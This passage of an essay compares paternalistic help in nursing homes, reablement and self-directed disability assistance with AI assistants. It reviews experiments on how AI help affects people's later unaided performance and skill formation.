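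Some residents also want others to push them. One resident interviewed in *Residents' experiences of paternalism in nursing homes* described saying no to staff, who replied that the resident could do a little more, and then mostly managing it. The resident was glad that somebody didn't give up on them. Another, who felt very unwell, had left decisions to the caregivers because they were the ones who knew about such things.

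### Training staff to help less

Baltes, Neumann and Zank tried to change the pattern in 1994, in two Berlin care homes and a geriatric clinic. Caregivers attended ten group sessions on communication, ageing and how to change behaviour. Each then chose one resident and planned how to help that person relearn a task such as shaving. The researchers filmed the two together and reviewed the recordings with the caregiver. They also observed ordinary care for six weeks before and six weeks after the programme, comparing 14 trained caregivers with 13 untrained ones.

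According to Lukas, the trained caregivers supported dependence significantly less often than the untrained ones, and supported independence more often. Their residents also did more for themselves. This is the best evidence that the caregivers' behaviour was affecting the residents, because changing one changed the other. But the study was small, and trained caregivers still supported dependence more often than they did anything else. They became significantly less likely to take over when a resident was acting independently, but not significantly more likely to encourage it. The residents may therefore have improved more because caregivers held back than because they gave praise.

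A shorter course had less effect on behaviour. Sánchez-Izquierdo, Santacreu and colleagues (2019), in *A training intervention to reduce paternalistic care and promote autonomy*, gave 47 Spanish caregivers three one-hour sessions of role-play and discussion. Afterwards they approved less of paternalistic care than 71 colleagues who hadn't taken part, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much autonomy-promoting care they reported at their centres. The groups weren't well matched, because the trained caregivers had volunteered and the others had declined. About half of the comparison group also didn't return the questionnaire straight after the training.

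### Reablement at home

*Reablement* applies a similar idea to people living at home. For a limited time, usually six to 12 weeks, a team helps an older person relearn the daily tasks that matter to them, such as showering or getting to the shops, so that they need less help afterwards. Ordinary home care has no set end date. Many services have adopted reablement partly because they hope to save money, which is a reason to check carefully whether it works.

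The Cochrane review *Time-limited home-care reablement services* found only two qualifying trials in its 2015 search, with 811 participants in total. People who had reablement were functioning slightly better after nine to 12 months, but the reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality and were unsure whether the effect was real. Legg, Gladman and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of the evidence on home care reablement services*, found no studies that met their criteria and complained that nobody had properly defined the treatment or whom it was for.

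Newer reviews don't necessarily fill this gap. *The components and effects of home rehabilitation on activities of daily living* covers trials published up to September 2025, but it leaves out programmes delivered mainly by home-help staff, the people whose habits Baltes's work is about. A physiotherapist who visits to build up someone's strength is adding treatment, so a good result wouldn't show that the regular carer should stop doing up that person's buttons.

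### The New Zealand trial

Kerse, Peri and colleagues (2008) tested a related programme in a much larger trial, *Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls*. They recruited 682 residents of 41 residential care homes in New Zealand and randomly assigned each home to the activity programme or a control group. In the activity homes, a nurse helped each resident choose a personal goal and then turned the movements it required into daily practice. Someone who struggled to get out of a chair might begin by standing up five times, twice a day. The regular care assistants were supposed to supervise the exercises. Residents in the control homes had their usual care and two social visits.

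Over a year, the programme made no difference overall to residents' function, quality of life or falls, but the results differed by cognitive status. Among residents with normal cognition, self-reported leg function fell less in the activity group (from 48.8 to 47.7 points) than in the comparison group (from 49.5 to 46.5). Kerse and colleagues doubted that a difference this size mattered in practice, and the groups did not differ on tests of balance and mobility. Residents with impaired cognition did not benefit, and after the programme, marked symptoms of depression were more common among those who had taken part than among those in the comparison group.

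Why that happened is unclear. Someone who keeps failing at an exercise, or can't remember why a care assistant wants them to stand up again, might well get upset. The finding could also be due to chance, because depression was a secondary outcome and the researchers checked many outcomes. Still, the programme may have done harm, which most people would not have expected.

Poor uptake may explain some of the disappointing result. The nurses reported that 44% of residents in the activity group did few or no sessions, and care assistants filled in less than half of the checklists. However, residents who did more sessions didn't improve more than the others, and neither did the 57% who reached their goal. The trial is also better evidence about extra practice than about what happens when carers stop taking over, so it wasn't a direct test of Baltes's theory. It added exercises to the day, but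 an assistant could supervise a resident standing up from a chair five times and then dress them as usual.

### An assistant that answers every request

An AI assistant that answers every request has something in common with the staff Baltes watched. It responds when someone wants help and does nothing when they manage alone, because then nobody has opened it. It usually has little information about what the person could do unaided. The likeness is closest when it does more than the person asked. Someone who asks whether one sentence in an email they wrote sounds rude, and gets the whole email back rewritten, is in much the same position as Ruth with her buttons.

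But Ruth didn't ask for help with her buttons. Residents in Baltes's 1987 Berlin study very seldom asked for help either, and more than 80% of their dependent self-care consisted of going along with someone else. A person using an AI assistant normally asks for help, which is more like what happened in the children's homes. This difference could shrink as assistants start to act without a prompt, for instance by drafting replies to messages the user hasn't read yet.

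The reward is different too. Company was scarce in the care homes, and needing help was the surest way to get it. A lonely person can talk to a chatbot for hours without needing help, so they have no reason to do less for themselves to keep its attention. For most users the reward is a finished task. That may well lead them to practise less, but Baltes's studies of attention during morning care can't show whether it does. Avorn and Langer's design is more relevant because they tested people after the help had stopped. Researchers have since run similar experiments with AI.

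Little of this research applies to Anne's post, since she can't practise seeing. It is more relevant to tasks she could do or relearn, such as planning a route or writing a reply. Even then, the right help from her app would depend on whether she wants to keep up the skill or would rather spend the effort elsewhere, as with the pianist on her way to the music room.

The New Zealand trial gives companies a reason to be cautious about responding to Baltes's findings with an assistant that urges everyone to do more for themselves. Nurses in the trial met each resident and fitted the exercises to a goal the resident had chosen, but the people with impaired cognition gained nothing and may have become more depressed. An assistant that gave every user the same encouragement would know far less about them than the nurses knew about the residents.

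## Personal assistance directed by the disabled person

The care assistant who did up Ruth's buttons worked for the nursing home, so Ruth could neither instruct nor replace her. A personal assistant works for the disabled person. Tom, another invented example, would need two hours to dress himself because his hands are weak. He pays an assistant to dress him in fifteen minutes, and then he goes to work. Tom considers himself independent because he decides who dresses him, when, and in what, although an observer using Baltes's categories would record one dependent act after another.

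Disabled activists built the independent living movement in the United States from the 1960s onwards. Its central claim is that independence means controlling the decisions about one's life, and that a person can have it while needing help with almost everything. The UN now uses much the same definition. In *General comment No. 5 (2017) on living independently*, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN disability convention, describes independent living as "the freedom to choose and control". It warns against reducing this to "the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself". Its examples of such choices include when to go to bed, whether to keep a pet and whether to have candles on the table. The committee also insists that nobody loses the right to live independently by needing a great deal of support or by having an intellectual disability.

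On this view, if Tom gradually forgets how to do up his own buttons, he has given up a skill he didn't want to spend his mornings on, though he still has to get dressed when his assistant is ill.

### What the user controls

The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities reserves the term "personal assistance" for arrangements in which the disabled person controls the money and directs the service. The person can employ an assistant directly or contract with a provider, and can delegate the paperwork and still make the decisions. The person recruits, trains and supervises the assistant, who works one to one and can't be shared with other people without the person's consent. The committee complains that many providers use the term for services that don't meet these conditions.

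In the United States, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for a version of this in states that choose to offer it. Congress created the option in the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005. The rule that implements it, Federal Register's *Medicaid Program; Self-Directed Personal Assistance Services Program State Plan Option* (2008), credits the disability rights movement and the states that tried self-direction first. eCFR's *Service plan elements*, part of the online code of federal regulations, lists the user's powers, which include firing workers and setting their duties, hours and pay. By 2019, more than 1.1 million people in the United States were managing their own services, according to Mahoney and Putnam's *Participant and Caregiver Views of Self-Direction of Home and Community Services* (2019).

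### The Cash and Counseling trials

Critics feared that frail or cognitively impaired people would hire unqualified helpers and come to harm. Arkansas, New Jersey and Florida tested this in the Cash and Counseling programme, which Carlson, Dale and colleagues (2005) evaluated in *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being*. Between 1998 and 2002, 5,581 adults volunteered (2,008 in Arkansas, 1,755 in New Jersey and 1,818 in Florida). The programme randomly assigned them either to a group that could take a monthly allowance or to one that stayed with the usual system, in which an agency chose and scheduled the workers.

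The median allowance was $313 in Arkansas, $829 in Florida and $1,097 in New Jersey. People could spend it on workers or equipment, with a counsellor's advice and help with payroll. Many hired family members. Among older people in Arkansas and New Jersey who received the allowance and had paid help, 57% employed a son or daughter.

After nine months, the researchers interviewed 4,751 of the volunteers, or someone answering for them, by telephone. Each cell below gives the percentage among people offered the allowance, then the percentage in the comparison group. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

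| Group | Unmet need for help with tasks such as bathing and dressing | Very satisfied with care arrangements | Paid helper did not come as scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, under 65 | 25.8 / 41.0 | 71.0 / 41.9 | 7.7 / 28.5 |
| Arkansas, 65 and over | 35.9 / 36.5* | 68.3 / 54.0 | 17.7 / 30.1 |
| New Jersey, under 65 | 46.1 / 54.5 | 51.9 / 35.0 | 11.3 / 24.4 |
| New Jersey, 65 and over | 44.1 / 57.7 | 56.5 / 36.6 | 9.7 / 18.0 |
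| Florida, under 60 | 26.7 / 33.8 | 68.2 / 48.0 | 14.4 / 24.5 |
| Florida, 60 and over | 42.8 / 46.5* | 50.0 / 46.9* | 20.9 / 20.1* |

The programme made the least difference to older people in Florida, probably because few of them used it. Only 39% of those offered the allowance and still living at home were receiving it at nine months, compared with 72% of older people in Arkansas. The measured effects include people who never took up the offer, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

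The fears about health did not come true. Carlson and colleagues compared 11 measures of injury and ill health, such as falls, bedsores and nights in hospital, in each of the six groups. Twelve of these 66 comparisons significantly favoured the allowance and none favoured agency care, whereas chance alone would produce about three significant differences, counting both directions. In New Jersey, for example, 13.2% of older people offered the allowance had fallen in the past month, against 20.4% of the comparison group. People reported these problems by telephone, though, and those who are happy with their care may report fewer. On a measure outside these 11, younger adults in Florida who were offered the allowance did worse, with 96.9% still alive and living outside hospitals and nursing homes, compared with 99.0% of the others. With so many comparisons, that difference could easily be due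 to chance.

It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from control. Arkansas was short of care workers, and only 67.8% of younger adults in its comparison group had any paid care at nine months, compared with 94.5% of those offered the allowance. But both groups averaged about 23 hours of paid care over two weeks, and those offered the allowance had less unpaid care, so extra hours can't explain why they were more satisfied. Some of the difference might come from being able to pay a daughter who was already helping, or from disappointment in the comparison group, whose members had all volunteered for an allowance and not received one.

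Giving people control also did little to reduce unwanted help, a problem Baltes would have recognised. Between 26% and 40% of people offered the allowance said their paid helpers gave them help they didn't want, and no group's rate differed significantly from the comparison group's. Someone who can dismiss a helper may still find it hard to tell her own son to let her finish the washing-up. An AI assistant might be easier to refuse, because doing so wouldn't hurt anyone's feelings, but the user would still have to notice that it was doing too much.

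Later research supports the finding on unmet needs more strongly than it supports any wider benefit. *The effects of Direct Payments on the well-being of older adults*, an English study of 568 people, compared those who managed their own care money with similar people who used managed services. Those who managed their own money were about 20 percentage points less likely to have an unmet need, but the two groups did not differ significantly in depression or quality of life. The study was not a randomised trial, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A review, *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities*, describes a study by Glendinning and colleagues that found no significant differences in self-rated health.

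Many needs also remained unmet, as the table shows. *Unmet Needs in Self-Directed HCBS Programs* (Mahoney, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) drew on 76 case studies of Cash and Counseling participants and found health problems, unsuitable surroundings and family caregivers who needed a break, which choosing one's own assistant doesn't provide.

### Backup plans

Helpers failed to turn up under both systems. Under Medicaid's rules for self-directed care, each user's service plan must identify risks and include "a written individualized backup plan for mitigating those risks", according to eCFR. eCFR's *Basis, scope, and definitions* requires the backup plan to cover any "critical contingencies or incidents" that could endanger the person's health or welfare. It doesn't mention absent workers, but an absent worker is clearly such a contingency for someone who can't get out of bed alone. The backup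 plan must not have "the 911 emergency system or other emergency system as the sole backup".

Other Medicaid programmes have similar requirements of varying strength. The eCFR rules for Community First Choice, which funds attendant care at home, list backup plans among the measures for reducing risk. For home and community services more generally, slides from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, call for backup plans only "when needed".

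People who download an AI assistant at home usually have no such plan, because nobody has asked them what they would do without it. Anne's plan could fit on one page. It might list a neighbour who will read her post and a pharmacist who can confirm a dose over the phone, and include a reminder that the raised dot on the oven marks 200. An assistant could help her write it, but she would need a copy she can read when the assistant is down.

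Medicaid could conceivably already require planning for an AI assistant's failure in some cases. States may let people spend their care budget on items that replace human help, and federal regulations (eCFR) give a microwave oven as an example. If a state approved an AI subscription on the same grounds, the AI's failure would be an obvious risk for the service plan to cover.

### Notice and transfer

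Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, a doctor may stop treating a patient but must give notice "long enough in advance to permit the patient to secure another physician" (*Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship*, AMA 2022). The doctor must also "facilitate transfer of care when appropriate". When the relationship begins, the doctor should warn of "any foreseeable impediments to continuity of care". The AMA's list of patients' rights promises "sufficient notice and reasonable assistance in making alternative arrangements for care" while a patient still needs treatment (AMA 2016).

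These are professional standards, and "when appropriate" leaves doctors a lot of discretion. The code bases the length of notice on how long the patient needs to find someone else, so a patient in a remote area should get more warning than one in a city. This approach would work well for AI. Giving every user the same few weeks' notice may be fair to a programmer but very unfair to someone who took a year to learn the assistant. The duty to warn at the start would also suit AI, since a company can tell people when they sign up that it expects to replace the model.

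Transfer is more difficult because a company that withdraws an assistant may leave users with nothing similar, whereas a patient whose doctor gives them up can still turn to the rest of the profession. Handing over information may not be enough either. In *What's going to happen after I'm gone?*, by Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues (2026), the mother of a man with an intellectual disability recalls telling his new support worker that he was left-handed, yet the worker took six months to realise it. An AI company that lets departing users export their history has met only part of the duty if no other assistant can use the file.

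### Dignity of risk

Safeguards can also become a reason to forbid things. The American writer Robert Perske argued against this in a 1972 article on people with intellectual disabilities, using the phrase *dignity of risk*. He wrote that ordinary life involves risk, and that carers who remove all of it also take away some of the person's dignity and the chance to develop. Medicaid's definition of a backup plan allows the user to argue for taking a risk, because the risks and how to handle them must be "the result of discussion and negotiation" among the people who write the plan, and the user can be one of them.

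Tyshka and colleagues interviewed 16 parents from 13 American families whose sons and daughters, aged 20 to 46, were preparing to live more independently. The parents typically prompt a task, help with it and then check the result, and they gradually withdraw each kind of help when they can. One is replacing physical guidance with spoken prompts. Another used to ask about each chore and now just tells their son to check the schedule. He relies on a calendar where he used to rely on his parents, and he can take it with him to a new home.

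Fading means letting people make mistakes. "If he makes a mistake, who cares?" said one parent, and another thought mistakes taught her daughter to solve problems, though she wouldn't let her use the stove. The parent who didn't mind mistakes had left the son to take his own medicine, and didn't learn that he had stopped until a check-up produced alarming lab results. The family now watches him take it every day. Forgetting a dryer sheet does little harm and teaches something, whereas skipping pills can do serious damage before anyone notices. An AI assistant could use the same distinction, letting people make minor, visible mistakes and stepping in on the others.

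Parents also misjudge what their children can do. One parent didn't know their son could cook a pizza in the oven until he went ahead and did it. Others admitted taking over when they were in a hurry. The researchers didn't interview any of the adult children, so it is unclear how many wanted their parents to step back sooner, or which skills they cared about learning.

The left-handed man's mother wanted an AI that would detect which steps he had mastered and drop those prompts without her having to reprogram it. It would also need to restore them, because he loses skills that nobody practices with him. Both would require monitoring him closely, but many of the parents wanted technology kept out of bedrooms and bathrooms, where people do much of their washing and dressing.

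### Who the assistant answers to

An AI assistant does not meet the UN committee's conditions, even when it does exactly what Tom asks. Tom's human assistant takes instructions from him, but an AI assistant also follows instructions from the company that runs it. The company can change the AI without asking him, and it sets its own rules on how far the AI should encourage reliance. Tom can train his human assistant to do things his way, but he can adjust the AI only as far as the company allows. He can dismiss the AI by cancelling his subscription, but this is little help if he has no comparable service to switch to.

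Human helpers can have divided loyalties too. In the Florida trial, 86% of younger adults, most of whom had developmental disabilities, had appointed a representative to help manage their care or manage it for them. Florida let the representative also be the paid worker, but Arkansas and New Jersey didn't, because approving work and being paid for it is a conflict of interest. Medicaid now gives each user in its self-directed option a supports broker, an adviser who, according to the eCFR, "is an agent of the participants and takes direction from the participants". But the broker also monitors participants' health and spending under a protocol written by the state.

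Care rules address some of these conflicts by requiring disclosure. If an organisation that provides services also helps write someone's plan, the US federal regulations in the eCFR require the state to make sure the user knows about both roles and to have controls against conflicts of interest. An AI company could likewise tell users when an answer serves its own interests, such as a recommendation to buy a paid upgrade. Tom still wouldn't have control, but he would know when to get a second opinion.

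*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* proposes that designers aim for a more demanding standard, *relational sovereignty*, which is the disabled person's authority to decide when to act alone, when to rely on others and on what terms. Its analysis of 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology found that researchers often wrote "autonomy" when they meant doing things alone.

They treat these as two separate scales, which helps with cases like Anne's. If her neighbour reads the post whenever she asks and keeps quiet about the bills, Anne is relying on another person but on her own terms. If the app's maker decides that it will summarise letters instead of reading them out, she is managing without her neighbour but on the company's terms. In their usage, only the second situation would be dependence, because the word refers to terms that someone else imposes.

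That leaves out what would happen if the help disappeared. Even if Anne chose her app freely and likes everything about it, it can't read her letter to her when the servers are down. Deciding also means little if she has only one option, so a company that took this standard seriously would have to make it easy for her to use a competitor's app or ask a neighbour instead.

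## Experiments in which an AI helper is taken away

Someone whose app works every day can't easily tell what she could still do without it. One way to find out is to take the help away and test her, as Avorn and Langer did with their jigsaw puzzle. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this with a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

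### Fractions with and without GPT-5

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Liu and colleagues randomly chose 191 of them to have a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12 problems. They had given the chatbot each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The chat window then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The other 163 people, the control group, had no AI at any point. Participants saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved.

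While they had the chatbot, people solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. After it was taken away, they solved 57% of the remaining problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Skipping explains only part of the gap in solved problems, because the AI group also got fewer of the problems they attempted right (about 71%, compared with about 83% in the control group).

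The experiment had a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues point out. They wanted to study only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This rule removed people who were bad at fractions from the control group, but people who were just as bad could stay in the AI group by copying GPT-5's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group.

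This could explain the whole result. If the AI group had as many weak members as the control group, about 44 of its 185 remaining members were people the researchers would have dropped from the control group. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems, the others must have averaged about 75%, almost the same as the control group. That is the worst case, but people who can't solve three of 12 problems probably don't do well on the next three either.

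Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 667 new people. Everyone now began by attempting three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. Because losing part of the screen might itself discourage people, the control group also got a panel of worked examples that disappeared when the chatbot did.

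With the flaw fixed, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The AI group solved 71% of the last three problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in solved problems remained when Liu and colleagues counted only people who had got all three easy problems right (78% against 85%). However, one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem, so some people may have remembered the answer instead of working it out.

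The remaining experiment tested reading comprehension instead of fractions. Each of its 201 participants read pairs of short texts and answered a multiple-choice question about each pair. After five questions with GPT-5, people answered 76% of the next three correctly on their own, compared with 89% in the control group. They skipped 8% of those questions, compared with 1% in the control group. Both differences were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. The AI group skipped roughly 20 questions and the control group two or three, so a few bored people could have caused much of the gap in skipping.

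The evidence that AI help lowers people's scores right afterwards is therefore fairly good, though the effect on fractions was small. The evidence that it makes people give up is weaker, because the increase in skipping was clear in the reading experiment but not in the larger, corrected fraction experiment.

The participants also lost nothing by giving up. Someone who gives up on a bus timetable misses her appointment, so she has more reason to keep trying. But everyday tasks can take much longer than a fraction problem, which gives people more chances to quit. Some participants may have quit because they were annoyed at losing the chatbot, and that annoyance would wear off.

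Liu and colleagues suggest two other reasons why people might give up. A chatbot that answers in seconds could change how long people think a task should take, so working alone feels slower than before. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out that they could have solved it. The experiments didn't test either explanation. The second would explain why the nursing home residents lost confidence after getting help with the jigsaw, but it would happen more slowly in daily life, where people have years of experience of what they can do.

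### Answers and hints

At the end of Liu and colleagues' corrected fraction experiment, most people in the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. The table shows how each group did on the three problems they attempted alone.

| Use of the chatbot | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
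| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and people who asked for answers did worse than everyone else. Because people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, these groups may have differed to begin with, so the results don't establish that hints are safe or that answers are harmful.

The people who ignored the chatbot show that this is a real problem. They beat the control group by 12 points, and the chatbot can't have taught them anything because they didn't use it. They were presumably better at fractions or more willing to work at them. The groups scored similarly on the three problems at the start, but those were too few and too easy to reveal much. People who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less willing to work at them. Someone who wants to finish quickly and get paid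 will ask the chatbot for answers while it is available and press "skip" once it is removed.

A better test would assign people at random to a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives hints. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran nearly this test with almost a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and a third group had a tutor built on the same model that gave hints without revealing the answer.

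Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students with books, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those with books, or about 27 points out of 100 instead of 32. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those with books. So the tutor's hints prevented the harm but didn't help students learn more, despite the higher practice scores.

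Teachers had also given the tutor correct solutions and lists of common mistakes. The plain chatbot had neither, and it was right only about half the time when asked "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. Students who used it might therefore have done badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on exam questions when the chatbot had tended to get the matching practice problem wrong, and concluded that errors were not the main cause. The fraction experiments support this conclusion, because GPT-5 had the correct solutions and people who used it still did worse afterwards.

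The students misjudged how the AI had affected them. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether AI has weakened their skills. A user whose assistant lets her choose which skills to keep may also need an occasional test to know whether she is keeping them.

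### People who never had the skill

These results don't quite show deskilling. Everyone in the fraction experiments was practising, and the people without AI got more practice, so the AI group could have scored lower just because the control group had improved. People who asked for answers solved a smaller share of the last three problems than of the three easy ones at the start, but the last three were harder overall. Avorn and Langer's residents, in contrast, got worse at the same kind of task.

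The Next Web's *Never-skilling* takes its title from a new term for failing to gain a skill in the first place. Its main example is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study of 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a set of tools for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

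The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they had more practice. Using AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent several minutes writing their questions.

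Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and grouped the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Only two people had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. The AI users also chose how to work, so the same doubts apply as with the fractions. If the pattern is real, having the AI write the code is less of a problem than not working to understand it afterwards.

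The study also gives a reason to be wary of online experiments. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by moving to another platform and recording people's screens. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use other tools, and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators. It is hard to say how cheating would have affected their results. If people in the control group used AI during practice, the two groups would have become more alike, and the true effect would be larger than the measured one. If they used it in the test, the control group would have looked better than it was.

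### Tutoring trials that disagree

Longer trials in schools and universities have produced both gains and losses. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports an eight-week trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

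Students in the Gemini classes improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to above about 60% of it. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Students who were already good at maths gained the most.

A semester-long experiment with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland had the opposite result. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the fraction experiments) randomly assigned 30 instructors to have an AI tutor on their course website or not. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the tutor. Students with the tutor also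 participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college.

Nobody took this tutor away, so the trial doesn't measure what students could do without it. Course grades may also include marks for the activities students were skipping, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean they learned less. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could affect the result. Across all courses, including those without an exact match, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

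Students used the AI differently in the two trials. In Maryland, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. In Sierra Leone, the teacher planned the lesson and the AI mostly asked questions. This difference would fit Bastani and colleagues' finding about hints, but the trials also differed in the students' age, the subject, the model and how much other teaching was available, and comparing two trials can't separate the effects of all these differences.

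Differences in country and research team can't fully explain the conflicting results. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes two American studies by one researcher. In one, a little AI-based maths practice may have helped struggling middle schoolers, but in the other, an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and hurt their grades.

Several trials from autumn 2026 come closer to testing people without the AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared classes whose instructors built their own AI tools with classes that had none. Most assessments were supervised paper exams. Students in the AI classes scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. So using AI for coursework can improve unassisted performance when a teacher has designed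 the tool for the course.

A course on mathematical proofs had a less encouraging result. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes 153 students who were randomly assigned to get an AI support system earlier or later. Students with early access handed in better homework, but on a midterm exam without AI, they averaged 70 points and the others 71.5. After adjustment for scores on an earlier exam, the estimated loss from early access was 2.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of more than five points to a gain of less than one, so the better homework almost certainly didn't mean much more learning.

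*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It found that the AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, meaning that the two differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. That margin is nearly as large as the whole gain in Sierra Leone. The comparison is still useful because it measures AI against the help a person would otherwise have, which for many disabled people is help from another person.

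In British secondary schools, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations in science for students who revised with an AI platform called Medly. It has a similar problem to the first fraction experiment, because 31% of the 929 students who took the initial test didn't take the final one (33% in the ordinary revision group and 28% in the Medly group). This difference could make Medly look better than it is if the students who left ordinary revision were the more able ones, or worse if they were the weaker ones.

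The trials show that people's success with an AI is a poor guide to what they can do alone. The results don't support a general claim that AI help makes people less able. Students in Turkey did far better in practice but no better, or worse, in the exam. The proof students' homework improved, with no detectable gain in their midterm. An assistant's maker would miss this gap if it looked only at completed tasks.

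### From maths problems to daily life

Even the corrected fraction experiment provides little evidence about what happens over years. Liu and colleagues let people use GPT-5 for a few minutes and tested them as soon as it was removed. They note that the effect might fade within hours or build up with daily use. Bastani and colleagues' exams and Shen and Tamkin's quiz also came right after practice. To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers would need to test them again days or weeks later and see how quickly it returns with practice. Someone who is slow on her first route without a navigation app but fine on her third has lost much less of the skill than someone who still can't find her way.

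The people in these experiments also differ from those who depend most on assistants. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't do an easy fraction problem, and Shen and Tamkin recruited only people who already programmed every week. That makes sense in a study of practice, but it means the results apply to abilities a person has or could train, and don't apply to Anne's letter. None of the results reported here are broken down by disability, so they can't show whether a dyslexic student, for example, benefits from getting answers where a classmate would be better off with hints.

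The experiments also differ from daily life in what people would do without the AI. The control group in the fraction experiments was paid to take part and given a series of problems on a screen with no chat, so practising was the easiest thing to do. Someone who has trouble starting tasks may get no such practice at home without an assistant, so a fair comparison would be with what she did before she had one.

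Daily tasks also have a different purpose from schoolwork. A student does a fraction problem to learn fractions, so an answer that teaches her nothing defeats the purpose. When Anne asks which bus to take, she wants to catch the bus. If the assistant replied with a guiding question, she might miss the bus while working out the answer. Hints make more sense when she has decided to learn the route and isn't in a hurry.

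These gaps exist partly because the leading AI conferences have published little on the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at several of these conferences. Among 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on risks to thinking and mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and much of the relevant work appears in education and economics. But those fields mostly study students and workers, which may be why academic skills such as fractions have been studied more than everyday skills such as navigating bus routes.

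Removing help gradually could also have quite different effects from removing it all at once. In the fraction experiments, people had complete answers for one problem and nothing for the next. Rehabilitation teachers normally fade help, for instance by giving a full solution, then the first step, then only a hint. A third group whose help was faded this way would have shown whether the drop came from having had help or from losing it suddenly.

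A trial closer to daily life could recruit people who already plan their week with an assistant and would like to do more of it themselves. A randomly chosen half would get a version that leaves them slightly more of the planning each week, while the rest would keep the usual one. After three months, everyone would plan a week without the assistant, and again a month later. The researchers would count missed appointments and ask how tiring the planning was, because some people may be able to plan alone but need a whole day to do it.

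Such a trial couldn't take the assistant away without warning, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-5. Suddenly losing a chatbot is harmless in the middle of a fraction problem, but some of these people would be using their assistant to remember their medication. The researchers would have to tell participants in advance, leave the medication reminders switched on, and have someone ready to step in.

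## Skills after long use of an aid: pagers, satellite navigation, colonoscopy and flying

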